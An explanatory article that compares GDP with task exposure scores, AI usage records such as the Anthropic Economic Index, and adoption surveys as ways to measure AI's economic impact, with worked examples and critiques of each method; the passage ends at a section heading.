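# Task exposure scores, AI usage indices and adoption surveys as alternatives to GDP for tracking AI's economic impact

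## How AI appears in GDP, and the steps from a task to national output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The national accounts, the official statistics of output, income and spending that include GDP, have no entry for artificial intelligence (AI), so economists have also tried to observe its effects more directly with three kinds of measure. Task exposure scores rate how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. Usage indices classify what people do with AI systems, mostly using records from the companies that run them. Adoption surveys ask firms or workers whether they use AI. Judging these measures against GDP requires knowing what GDP already captures and how a saving on one task affects national output.

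### What GDP counts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, describes two ways to calculate the same total in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. One adds up spending: household consumption, private investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. The other adds up value added, which is what each producer makes minus the goods and services it uses up in production. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and uses $40 of flour and electricity has added $60. Subtracting the $40 avoids counting it twice, because it is already included in the output of the miller and the power company.

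GDP in current dollars rises when prices rise, so statisticians divide spending by price indices to get real output, the quantity produced. Total factor productivity is real output per unit of labour and capital combined. If an economy uses 1% more of both and produces 1.5% more, its total factor productivity has risen by about 0.5%. A technology that lets people make more from the same hours and machines should raise total factor productivity.

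### Following AI through the accounts

BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) worked through several hypothetical transactions in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. In one, a telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service application that includes AI. The national accounts treat such software as investment, so GDP rises by $100. GDP also rises by $100 if the company builds the application itself, with $50 of research and $50 of programming.

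AI that a firm uses up in making something else is an intermediate input, like a baker's flour. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI provider adds $25 of value, the software firm adds $75, and GDP rises by $100, the same as if programmers had written all the code themselves and the firm had charged the same price. Any time the tool saved should show up in the software firm's profits, but Highfill and colleagues concede that those gains are "not separately identifiable".

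Data centres enter GDP mainly as investment, but imported equipment does not itself raise GDP. If an American company buys a $100 server built in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP stays the same because the formula subtracts imports. The subtraction only removes foreign production that was counted in investment, as the St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) explains with a $30,000 imported car. If local electricians charge $20 to install the server, GDP rises by $20.

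Accounting for imports can greatly reduce the estimated contribution of AI investment to GDP. In October 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that, excluding data centres and information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of that year. The calculation removed this investment but did not adjust for the matching imports. A year later, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, and found a much smaller effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Assuming that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, Furman estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including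 the effect of the stock market boom that came with it.

Furman warns that this is one model and "not the definitive truth", and notes that the true import share may be higher, which would shrink the effect further. The estimate also covers only what building data centres has added through demand. It leaves out any effect AI has had on productivity, including any direct return on the new machines.

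Federal Reserve staff estimated that AI investment contributed about 0.73 percentage point to first-quarter growth of 2.1% at an annual rate, even after net imports of computers and parts had subtracted 0.45 point, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). This estimate and Furman's measure different things, so they need not agree. The staff added up components of GDP, including software and power infrastructure, to calculate a contribution to one quarter's annualised growth. Furman compared the level of GDP with that of a simulated economy without the boom, where interest rates would have been lower and other investment a little stronger.

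Quality improvements count towards real output only through price indices. If a $100 software subscription becomes twice as useful at the same price, a statistician who can measure the improvement will record a halving of the price and a doubling of real output, while one who cannot will record no change. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that software price indices are often too coarse or too slow to capture such improvements, particularly when a vendor adds AI features to an existing product. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), suggests that added AI features may be part of the reason software prices have risen lately. To the extent that customers are paying more for a better product, statisticians using an index that misses the improvement will record growth as inflation.

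GDP hardly captures the use of free chatbots. A household's paid subscription counts as consumption, but a free conversation involves no sale, so the national accounts have no price at which to record it.

### Missing value and missing causes

People who say that GDP fails to capture AI often conflate two complaints. One is that GDP leaves out much of the value AI creates. The other is that even where GDP records output correctly, it doesn't show whether AI caused it.

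Free chatbots are the usual example of value that GDP misses, and economists have tried to estimate that value by measuring consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a demand curve to the share who refused each amount, and the area under the curve gave an average value of $124.50 a month per user. Across about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026, as growth in users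 more than offset a slight fall in the average valuation.

The $172 billion would equal roughly half a percent of US GDP, but the estimate is uncertain. The median user would have given up the tools for about $11 a month. The average, $124.50, is much higher because 12% of users refused even the top offer of $500. Counting them at $500 each accounts for about $60 of the average. This cap lowers the estimate, since some of them might have held out for far more. But the offers were hypothetical, and answers to such offers are an unreliable guide to behaviour. Nearly half the respondents also used the tools for work, so some of what they valued may already be in GDP as their employers' output.

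Economists designed GDP to measure market production, not welfare, so leaving out a large consumer surplus is no more an error than leaving out unpaid childcare or clean air. Some omissions, however, are failures by GDP's own standard. The accounts miss some quality improvements, and they treat most of what firms spend on retraining staff, redesigning workflows and assembling data for AI as a running cost, although it builds something lasting. Brookings includes the building of models in this category, which fits poorly with the BEA example in which software made in-house counts as investment.

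Defenders add that a large productivity effect should show up eventually. If AI lets a firm do the same work in fewer hours, it can sell more or charge less, and the people it no longer needs can produce something else. Either way, real output per hour rises. The difficulty is timing. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that technologies with very wide uses usually improve and fall in cost first, then firms invest in and adopt them, and only then does aggregate productivity measurably rise. Carollo and colleagues think large and persistent effects are likely, but find that the effect on aggregate productivity is small so far.

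Even so, GDP does not identify the causes of growth. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues mostly do not credit AI, because the rise appears to have begun before generative AI spread. They had to reason from timing because the productivity figures do not separate AI from other causes. The BEA's detailed tables distinguish three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking but have no product category solely for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, state that no line item identifies AI's economic impact, so they use indirect estimates. More direct measures might fill this gap.

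### From tasks to output

Most of those measures start from tasks, the units of work within an occupation. A bookkeeper, for instance, records transactions, checks figures and reconciles accounts, and AI may be good at one of these and poor at another. The standard list is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their roughly 19,000 tasks. O*NET does not record how many hours workers spend on each task, so researchers have to add weights, usually from wages, to turn a share of tasks into a share of the economy's work.

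A short formula then connects tasks to national output:

productivity gain = share of the economy's work that AI can affect × share of that work where AI is actually used × average cost saving where it is used

Hulten's theorem links cost savings in one activity to productivity across the economy. Suppose an activity accounts for $5 of every $100 of costs in the economy, and a new tool makes it 10% cheaper. That frees 50 cents' worth of labour and capital to produce something else worth about 50 cents. Total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%, which is 5% times 10%.

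The best-known figures come from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), a ten-year forecast first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu put the share of work that AI can affect at about 20%, based on the exposure scores in "GPTs are GPTs". He put the share of that work where firms would find AI worth using within the decade at 23%, based on a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy's work. Early experiments on writing and customer support suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27% on the tasks it helped with. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on those tasks was about 14%. Multiplying 14% by 4.6% gives a saving of about 0.65% across the economy, or 0.66% with Acemoglu's unrounded inputs.

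That is 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage point a year. Nobody could detect an effect that small in GDP, because the growth rate changes by more than that from one quarter to the next. The argument that AI's effect must eventually appear in GDP therefore holds only if the effect is large. It could easily be large, because the formula multiplies its three inputs. Doubling all three raises the result eightfold, to about 5% over ten years, which would be hard to miss.

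The 0.66% figure should be read as a forecast of its time, because all three inputs describe the technology of 2023 or earlier. The 23% came from systems that interpret images, whereas the exposure scores and the experiments concerned language models. The formula also assumes that freed workers and machines find other productive uses, which takes time and may not happen for everyone. It holds each activity's share of the economy fixed, which is reasonable for a 10% saving but much less so for a 90% one. When a task becomes nearly free, firms may do much more of it or reorganise around it, in which case the formula understates the gain. Alternatively, the tasks that AI cannot do may become the bottleneck, and reducing the cost of the nearly free task further then achieves little.

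The formula also leaves out new products, new tasks for people, and any increase in productivity growth from AI speeding up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper presents itself as an account of AI's macroeconomic effects but sets aside the most important channels. The objection is fair if 0.66% is treated as a forecast of everything AI will do, and it has grown stronger since, as Carollo and colleagues report that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development directly. It is a weaker objection to using the formula to add up savings on existing work, which is how the direct measures fit into it.

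Exposure scores give the share of work that AI can affect. Usage records and adoption surveys help estimate the share for which people actually use it. The records show which tasks appear in conversations with one company's AI, while the surveys give the proportion of firms or workers that report any use, a cruder measure than the proportion of work. There is no similarly regular source for the average cost saving. Acemoglu took his figure from experiments, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has tried to estimate time savings from its own usage records.

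## Occupational exposure scores: "GPTs are GPTs"

The exposure scores that Acemoglu and many other researchers have since used come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The title is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth author, Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2023 and in *Science* in 2024. Figures below are from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

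### The labels and the three sums

For each of 19,265 tasks in O*NET, raters judged whether a large language model would at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. They chose between three labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a worker using ChatGPT or a similar plain interface could do the task in half the time or less.
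- **E2, exposure with added software:** the model alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

Raters gave tasks that depend on images a separate label, which the researchers merged with E2 in all their analyses. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers concede that the 50% threshold is "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. A task that AI makes 40% faster falls below the threshold and does not count as exposed.

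Eloundou and colleagues then scored each occupation in three ways. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels, the scores are:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its α is 0.2, its β is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its ζ is 0.6. "GPTs are GPTs" treats α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. It mostly reports β, which gives E2 tasks half credit because someone has to invest in the extra software first.

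### How many workers count as exposed

The paper is best known for its estimates that about 80% of American workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and about 19% are in occupations where at least half are. Both estimates use β and appear in the March 2023 preprint and a later revision.

The second estimate depends heavily on which sum is used. With the human ratings, 2.4% of workers are in occupations that reach 0.5 under α, 18.6% under β and 49.6% under ζ. The 19% figure is also usually worded loosely, because β is not a count of tasks. An occupation can reach a β of 0.5 with half its tasks at E1, or with every task at E2, which means ChatGPT alone would not speed up any of them enough. Counting every task with either label gives ζ, and therefore the 49.6% figure.

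In the later revision, Eloundou and colleagues also gave totals for tasks rather than workers. They estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of all tasks, and that added software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. A productivity forecast that multiplies exposure by other inputs, as Acemoglu's does, would more than triple if it used the higher share instead of the lower one.

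Exposure tends to rise with wages. It is higher in occupations that rely on writing and programming, and close to zero in much manual work. It is also lower in occupations that rely on science and critical thinking, which reflects what people expected of language models in early 2023.

### How far the raters agreed

The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. To save work, they mostly rated 2,087 broader activities from O*NET and applied the labels to the tasks, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. One activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

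GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated each task paired with its occupation. The researchers had adjusted the model's instructions so that its ratings would better match a sample of human labels.

The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Agreement could be high despite the low correlation because E1 was rare. The humans gave that label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so two raters assigning labels at random at those rates would still agree on about 75% of tasks. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that the humans labeled E1.

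Human and GPT-4 ratings agreed least on α, the only measure that doesn't require guessing about future software. Correlations were higher for β (0.59) and ζ (0.65), and averaging over an occupation's tasks brought the two sets of ratings even closer. Yet the human and GPT-4 lists of the five occupations with the highest α have no occupation in common. The human list starts with interpreters and translators, while GPT-4's starts with mathematicians.

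Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that exposure scores do not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, and that legal, social or economic barriers may prevent a technically possible time saving. In the later revision, they add that they make no predictions about when language models will develop or spread. They also note that most of the analysis fails if occupations do not really break down into separate tasks.

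### Re-rating the tasks in 2026

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) re-rated the tasks with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 2023 instructions described a system that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless it was supplied. The 2026 instructions describe one that plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. It has no custom links to a company's internal systems, so a task that needs such links is still rated E2.

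In the main version, each model also received recent news and research passages, along with facts about the occupation's working conditions. It had to split the task into two to five steps and base its label on the step that takes up most of the time. A model that can write up a medical examination but not perform it should therefore label the whole task E0.

Six of the seven models gave the E1 label more often than GPT-4 had in 2023. The big change was in the share of tasks labeled as needing extra software or image understanding, which fell from 41% with GPT-4 to between 12% and 24% with the newer models.

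Mouchel and colleagues then varied the weight on that class, which is 0.5 in β, and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Weight on E2 and image-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions of workers) | 2026 ratings (millions of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The 2023 column ranges from about 4% to about 57% of workers, although every number in it comes from the same labels. (At a weight of 0.5, the 2023 column gives 27.7% of workers rather than 18.6% because GPT-4's ratings are higher than the human ones.) The 2026 column varies less because fewer tasks are in the disputed class. Whether the share of exposed workers is higher under the new ratings than the old ones depends on the weight.

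The weight expresses how much unrealised potential should count, which depends on what the index is for, so more data would not settle it. Suppose everyone agrees that AI could halve the time a clerk spends on claims, but only after the insurer connects the AI to its records, which it has not done. Someone planning ten years of retraining might count the task in full, while someone explaining last year's output should count it as zero. Researchers could find out how many insurers have since built the connection, but that would measure adoption, and the answer would change every year.

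The ranking of occupations is less sensitive to the choice of weight than the count of workers is. At any weight of 0.5 or more, the 2023 scores have a rank correlation of 0.92 with a version of the new index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to records of Claude use. At a weight of zero, the correlation falls to 0.54.

Among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated E1 or E2, however, the old scores barely predict which ones people use AI for. Given one task with recorded use of Claude and one without, they would rank the used task higher about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The new ratings would do so 64% to 67% of the time, or 60% to 64% after rounding to the old three-value scale.

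The seven models that produced the 2026 ratings are fairly small but had to rate what much larger models can do, and no human raters have independently checked the labels.

### Testing the scores against payrolls

The best-known test of the scores uses them only to rank occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's β ratings and tracked employment by age, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll processor. The November 2025 version covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that ADP had served continuously from January 2021 to September 2025.

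Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same groups grew by over 8%. Firms with many exposed young workers might simply have had a bad few years, so the researchers also compared groups within each firm. For each age group, they fitted an equation of this form:

log of expected employment = firm-and-month effect + firm-and-exposure-group effect + γ

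The firm-and-month effect controls for shocks to the whole firm, such as higher interest rates, and the firm-and-exposure-group effect controls for the firm's usual mix of occupations. The remaining effect, γ, is the change in an exposure group's employment since October 2022, relative to the least exposed group at the same firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 16% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group. Estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

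In an August update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and replaced that headline with a simpler comparison. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

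The within-firm result did not hold up as well. After the researchers improved their matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes, the decline for the most exposed group under the original sample rules was only about 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline for the second most exposed group remained, at about 12%.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Across occupations, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. Controlling for the share of college graduates halves that gap to 9 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. In a sample of firms present since 2021 rather than 2018, the same control cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

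Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, in which case the smaller estimates are better. Or AI may replace the book knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the control removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. These explanations are hard to separate in the payroll data because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group.

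Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 points of the fall to the end of the pandemic boom. They argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, when employment reached its old relative level, whereas the decline continued for more than three years. A temporary boom is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but this does not rule out other lasting changes, such as remote work.

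Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual national survey of households. The margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) and disagree most for education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau's changes to its population weights in 2024 may explain some of the difference. Even so, the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

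The 2023 scores identify occupations where young people's employment has lagged at ADP's client firms, and five other exposure measures give similar patterns. These patterns do not show that AI was the cause, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The best hint of a mechanism comes from records of Claude conversations, which the researchers used to find that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not where they mostly work on tasks together with it. Exposure scores do not distinguish between these two kinds of use.

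### What a fixed score can track

The shortfall for young workers, by the kept-pace measure, grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The exposure scores stayed the same, so the whole increase came from the payroll data. Fixed scores are useful for following the same set of occupations over time. If the scores changed every year, occupations would move between groups, and a wider gap might reflect new ratings rather than lost jobs.

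The same stability means the scores cannot track AI's progress or spread. They would be identical today if language models had stopped improving in 2023 or if every firm had stopped using them. They also become less accurate about which tasks AI can affect, since a task that needed special software in 2023 may now need only a standard chatbot.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tried to measure how exposure changes as AI advances. They described five stages of AI to two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked what percentage of each O*NET task AI could perform at each stage. GPT-4o's average across 513 occupations was 25% for the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT, 33% for early chatbots, 48% for models that also handle images, 64% for reasoning models and 81% for autonomous agents. Claude's averages were a few points higher and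 rose similarly.

Dominski and Lee then compared the rise in exposure between the first and third stages with changes in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Using GPT-4o's scores, they found that an extra 10 points of exposure was associated with about 5.6% lower employment in an occupation and 0.64 points higher unemployment between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. They do not claim that AI caused this, and the link with employment is close to zero without controls for the workers' demographics and the type of work.

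The two models rated all five stages at about the same time from written descriptions, and the last stage was still largely hypothetical. The increase from 25% to 81% therefore reflects GPT-4o's predictions about each kind of AI, not measurements taken over time. Employment was most closely linked to the earliest step, from machine learning to the first chatbots. Dominski and Lee take this as a sign that firms adopt AI with a delay.

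Repeating the exercise with new models every few years does not automatically solve the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average task score was 0.35 in GPT-4's 2023 ratings. In the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues, it was 0.31 when the models received background evidence and had to work through the steps of each task, and 0.47 when they did not. Exposure appears to have fallen or risen since 2023 depending on the prompt, although AI plainly became more capable in that time. A usable time series would need to keep the same rubric and prompt in every round and change only the AI system being judged. Even then, it would track what AI could do, and tracking what people use it for would require separate evidence.

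## Usage records: the Anthropic Economic Index

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on what people do with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records of Claude use.

### From a conversation to an occupation

For the January 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled one million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and one million exchanges through its application programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. To protect privacy, Claude answers set questions about each anonymised transcript, and Anthropic reports a category only if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

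Anthropic's analysis software, Clio, next matches each conversation to an O*NET task. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), it converts the conversation and every task description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the task whose numbers are closest. An occupation's share of conversations is the sum of its tasks' shares. In November 2025 the most common task was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and a tenth of API exchanges. The text of a conversation usually doesn't reveal the user's job, so when an accountant asks Claude to repair a payroll script, the conversation counts toward the total for computing.

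Claude also labels how each person worked with it. Handing Claude a task counts as automation, whether the person has little back-and-forth with it or goes on to give feedback. Asking Claude for an explanation, refining a draft with it or having it check one's work counts as augmentation. On Claude.ai, augmentation was more common than automation in January 2025 (56% to 41%), less common in August, and more common again in November (52% to 45%). About three-quarters of API exchanges were automation.

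Such swings are hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that new product features encouraged collaboration in the autumn, but it had also switched to a newer Claude model for the labelling, a change that it says usually makes only a modest difference.

### What later editions added

In the first edition, 36% of occupations had recorded use for at least a quarter of their tasks. By January 2026 the figure was 49%, but it pools all the editions to that point, so a task that people brought to Claude in early 2025 and then stopped bringing would still count toward it.

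Anthropic (2025) added data on geography and business API traffic in September 2025. Its geographic measure divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in the January 2026 edition, so its share of use was about twice its share of that population. Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person was associated with about 0.7% more Claude use per person.

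The January edition introduced "primitives", Anthropic's term for basic estimates of how long a task would take with and without AI, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether Claude succeeded. Claude rated itself successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API exchanges. In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more.

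*Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition, updated the data to February. In June, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling, which made it possible to track use by the hour. Personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions on the day before the American filing deadline were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic also began classifying the outputs of conversations. The most common were explanations (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%).

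The June edition also included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic could link to their usage. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought they would likely lose their own job. The respondents were regular Claude users, only 12% of them women, and Anthropic does not present their views as representative of the population. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update, and no later edition had appeared.

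### Observed exposure

The index on its own counts conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned it into an occupation score that they call observed exposure. Mouchel and colleagues write out the rule for each task:

task score = 0, if the task has fewer than 100 recorded work uses or an Eloundou β below 0.5

task score = automation weight, otherwise

The automation weight runs from 0.5, when people always work on the task with Claude, to 1, when they fully automate it. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each.

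Suppose a job has three tasks. The first takes half of the worker's time, has 5,000 recorded work uses, all automated, and has a β of 1, so it scores 1. The second takes 30% of the time, has 150 uses, all collaborative, and has a β of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. The third takes the remaining 20% and has 2,000 uses, but the 2023 raters gave it a β of 0, so it scores 0. The job's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

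The third task shows that this measure of use still depends on the older ratings. A task scores zero, however often people use Claude for it, if the raters judged in 2023 that a language model would not help. This filter excludes little so far, since only 3% of recorded use is for tasks with a β of 0. It will matter more if AI becomes useful for work that the raters ruled out. It also means that testing the 2023 ratings against observed exposure is partly circular.

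Once a task has passed 100 uses, the volume of use hardly affects its score. If work use of every covered task grew tenfold with the same degree of automation, the scores would stay the same. Few tasks pass 100 uses. Mouchel and colleagues found a positive score for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match.

Observed exposure is far below theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, it was 33%, compared with 94% on the theoretical β measure. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations with zero observed exposure.

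Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no observed exposure. Unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their method would detect a gap of about one percentage point, so it would detect a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6% but could easily miss a rise of half a point.

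The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop among workers over 25. Young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their existing ones, taken different ones or gone back to study.

Anthropic also compared the scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, projected growth was about 0.6 points lower, whereas β alone showed no such relationship. Massenkoff and McCrory call this "some validation", but it is weak evidence because the projections are themselves forecasts, and they note that past projections have added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

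### From minutes saved to national productivity

The January 2026 edition also goes all the way from conversations to a figure for the whole economy. For each task, Claude estimates how long a person would need alone and how long the person needed with AI. On Claude.ai the averages were 3.1 hours and 15 minutes. Anthropic then applies Hulten's theorem in this form:

productivity gain = sum over tasks of [task's share of national wages × ln(time alone ÷ time with AI)]

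If AI cuts an hour-long task to ten minutes, the logarithm of that sixfold speedup is about 1.8. If the task accounts for 0.1% of national wages, it would add about 0.18% to productivity. Anthropic assumes that the total gain across tasks, and the extra investment it would encourage, arrive over ten years, and estimates that this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

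That is more than 25 times Acemoglu's figure, though his was for total factor productivity, which leaves out the extra investment. Anthropic's time savings are much larger than those in the early experiments that Acemoglu used. Anthropic's estimate also assumes widespread adoption, so it does not measure the middle term of the task formula, the share of suitable work where people actually use AI.

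Some of those conversations failed. When Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, the estimate fell from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data. In the ten-minute example, a success rate of two-thirds would cut the contribution from 0.18% to 0.12%. This adjustment assumes that a failed attempt saves no time, but it may also waste the user's time.

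Allowing for bottlenecks lowers the estimate again. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. If tasks substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), the estimate before the success adjustment was 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year. After the adjustment, it was about 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API.

Anthropic notes in a footnote that it counted only tasks with at least 200 observations in a million, a cut-off it chose because it reproduced an earlier estimate from a smaller sample. Counting every task with at least 15 observations would have given roughly 5 points a year. The headline number therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and the logs can't be used to determine the right one. Claude also estimated both the task times and the success rates. Anthropic reports that the time estimates correlate with actual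 times on software tasks, which is better evidence that they rank tasks correctly than that the times themselves are accurate.

### Whose work the conversations record

The main objection to this evidence is that one company's AI users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut compared shares of consumer Claude conversations with shares of American employment.

| Occupation group | Share of conversations | Share of jobs | Ratio |
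|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematical | 32% | 3.4% | 9.4 |
| Food preparation | 0.7% | 8.8% | 0.08 |

Computing work is over nine times as common in the conversations as in the workforce, and food preparation is about a twelfth as common. In the API data, computing's share was 52%, or 15 times its share of jobs. More conversations from the same users would not make the data match the workforce.

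Yin and Ogut ran the same employment analysis repeatedly, changing only the exposure measure. They used American Community Survey data for 2015 to 2024 to examine how employment in more exposed occupations changed after 2022. Across ten versions of the measure, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower using the earliest consumer Claude data and 0.22 points lower using the latest. When they used API conversations instead of consumer ones, the estimates became positive but were not statistically significant.

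They then reweighted the scores by each occupation's share of the workforce. The employment effect shrank by 93% for their version of Anthropic's composite measure, from 0.139 points to 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. It shrank by 42% and remained significant for a score based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users look more like the workforce. The published link with official job projections fell from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points of growth per standard deviation of exposure.

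The 93% figure probably overstates the distortion. Reweighting treats all over-representation as distortion, but programmers may appear so often in the logs partly because AI is more useful to them than to cooks. Yin and Ogut checked against a worker survey and found that workers in over-represented occupations also report using AI more at work.

Yin and Ogut's composite also seems to differ from the published observed exposure score. They describe it as the Eloundou ratings weighted by conversation shares, whereas the published score uses conversation counts mainly to check whether a task has reached 100 uses. Customer service representatives climb 145 places in Yin and Ogut's ranking after reweighting, but Massenkoff and McCrory already ranked them second, so they could not have climbed that far from their published position. The threshold does not remove the problem, though, because a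 task is less likely to reach 100 uses if the people who do it rarely use Claude.

The sensitivity to the data source is harder to dismiss. When Yin and Ogut replaced Anthropic's composite with the share of workers who say they use AI at work, higher use was associated with projected job growth 1.67 points *higher*. So the agreement with official projections, which Massenkoff and McCrory took as some validation, depends on the AI measure used. The employment estimates also don't isolate AI's effect, since six of the ten measures picked up diverging trends before 2022.

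### When workers describe the same tasks

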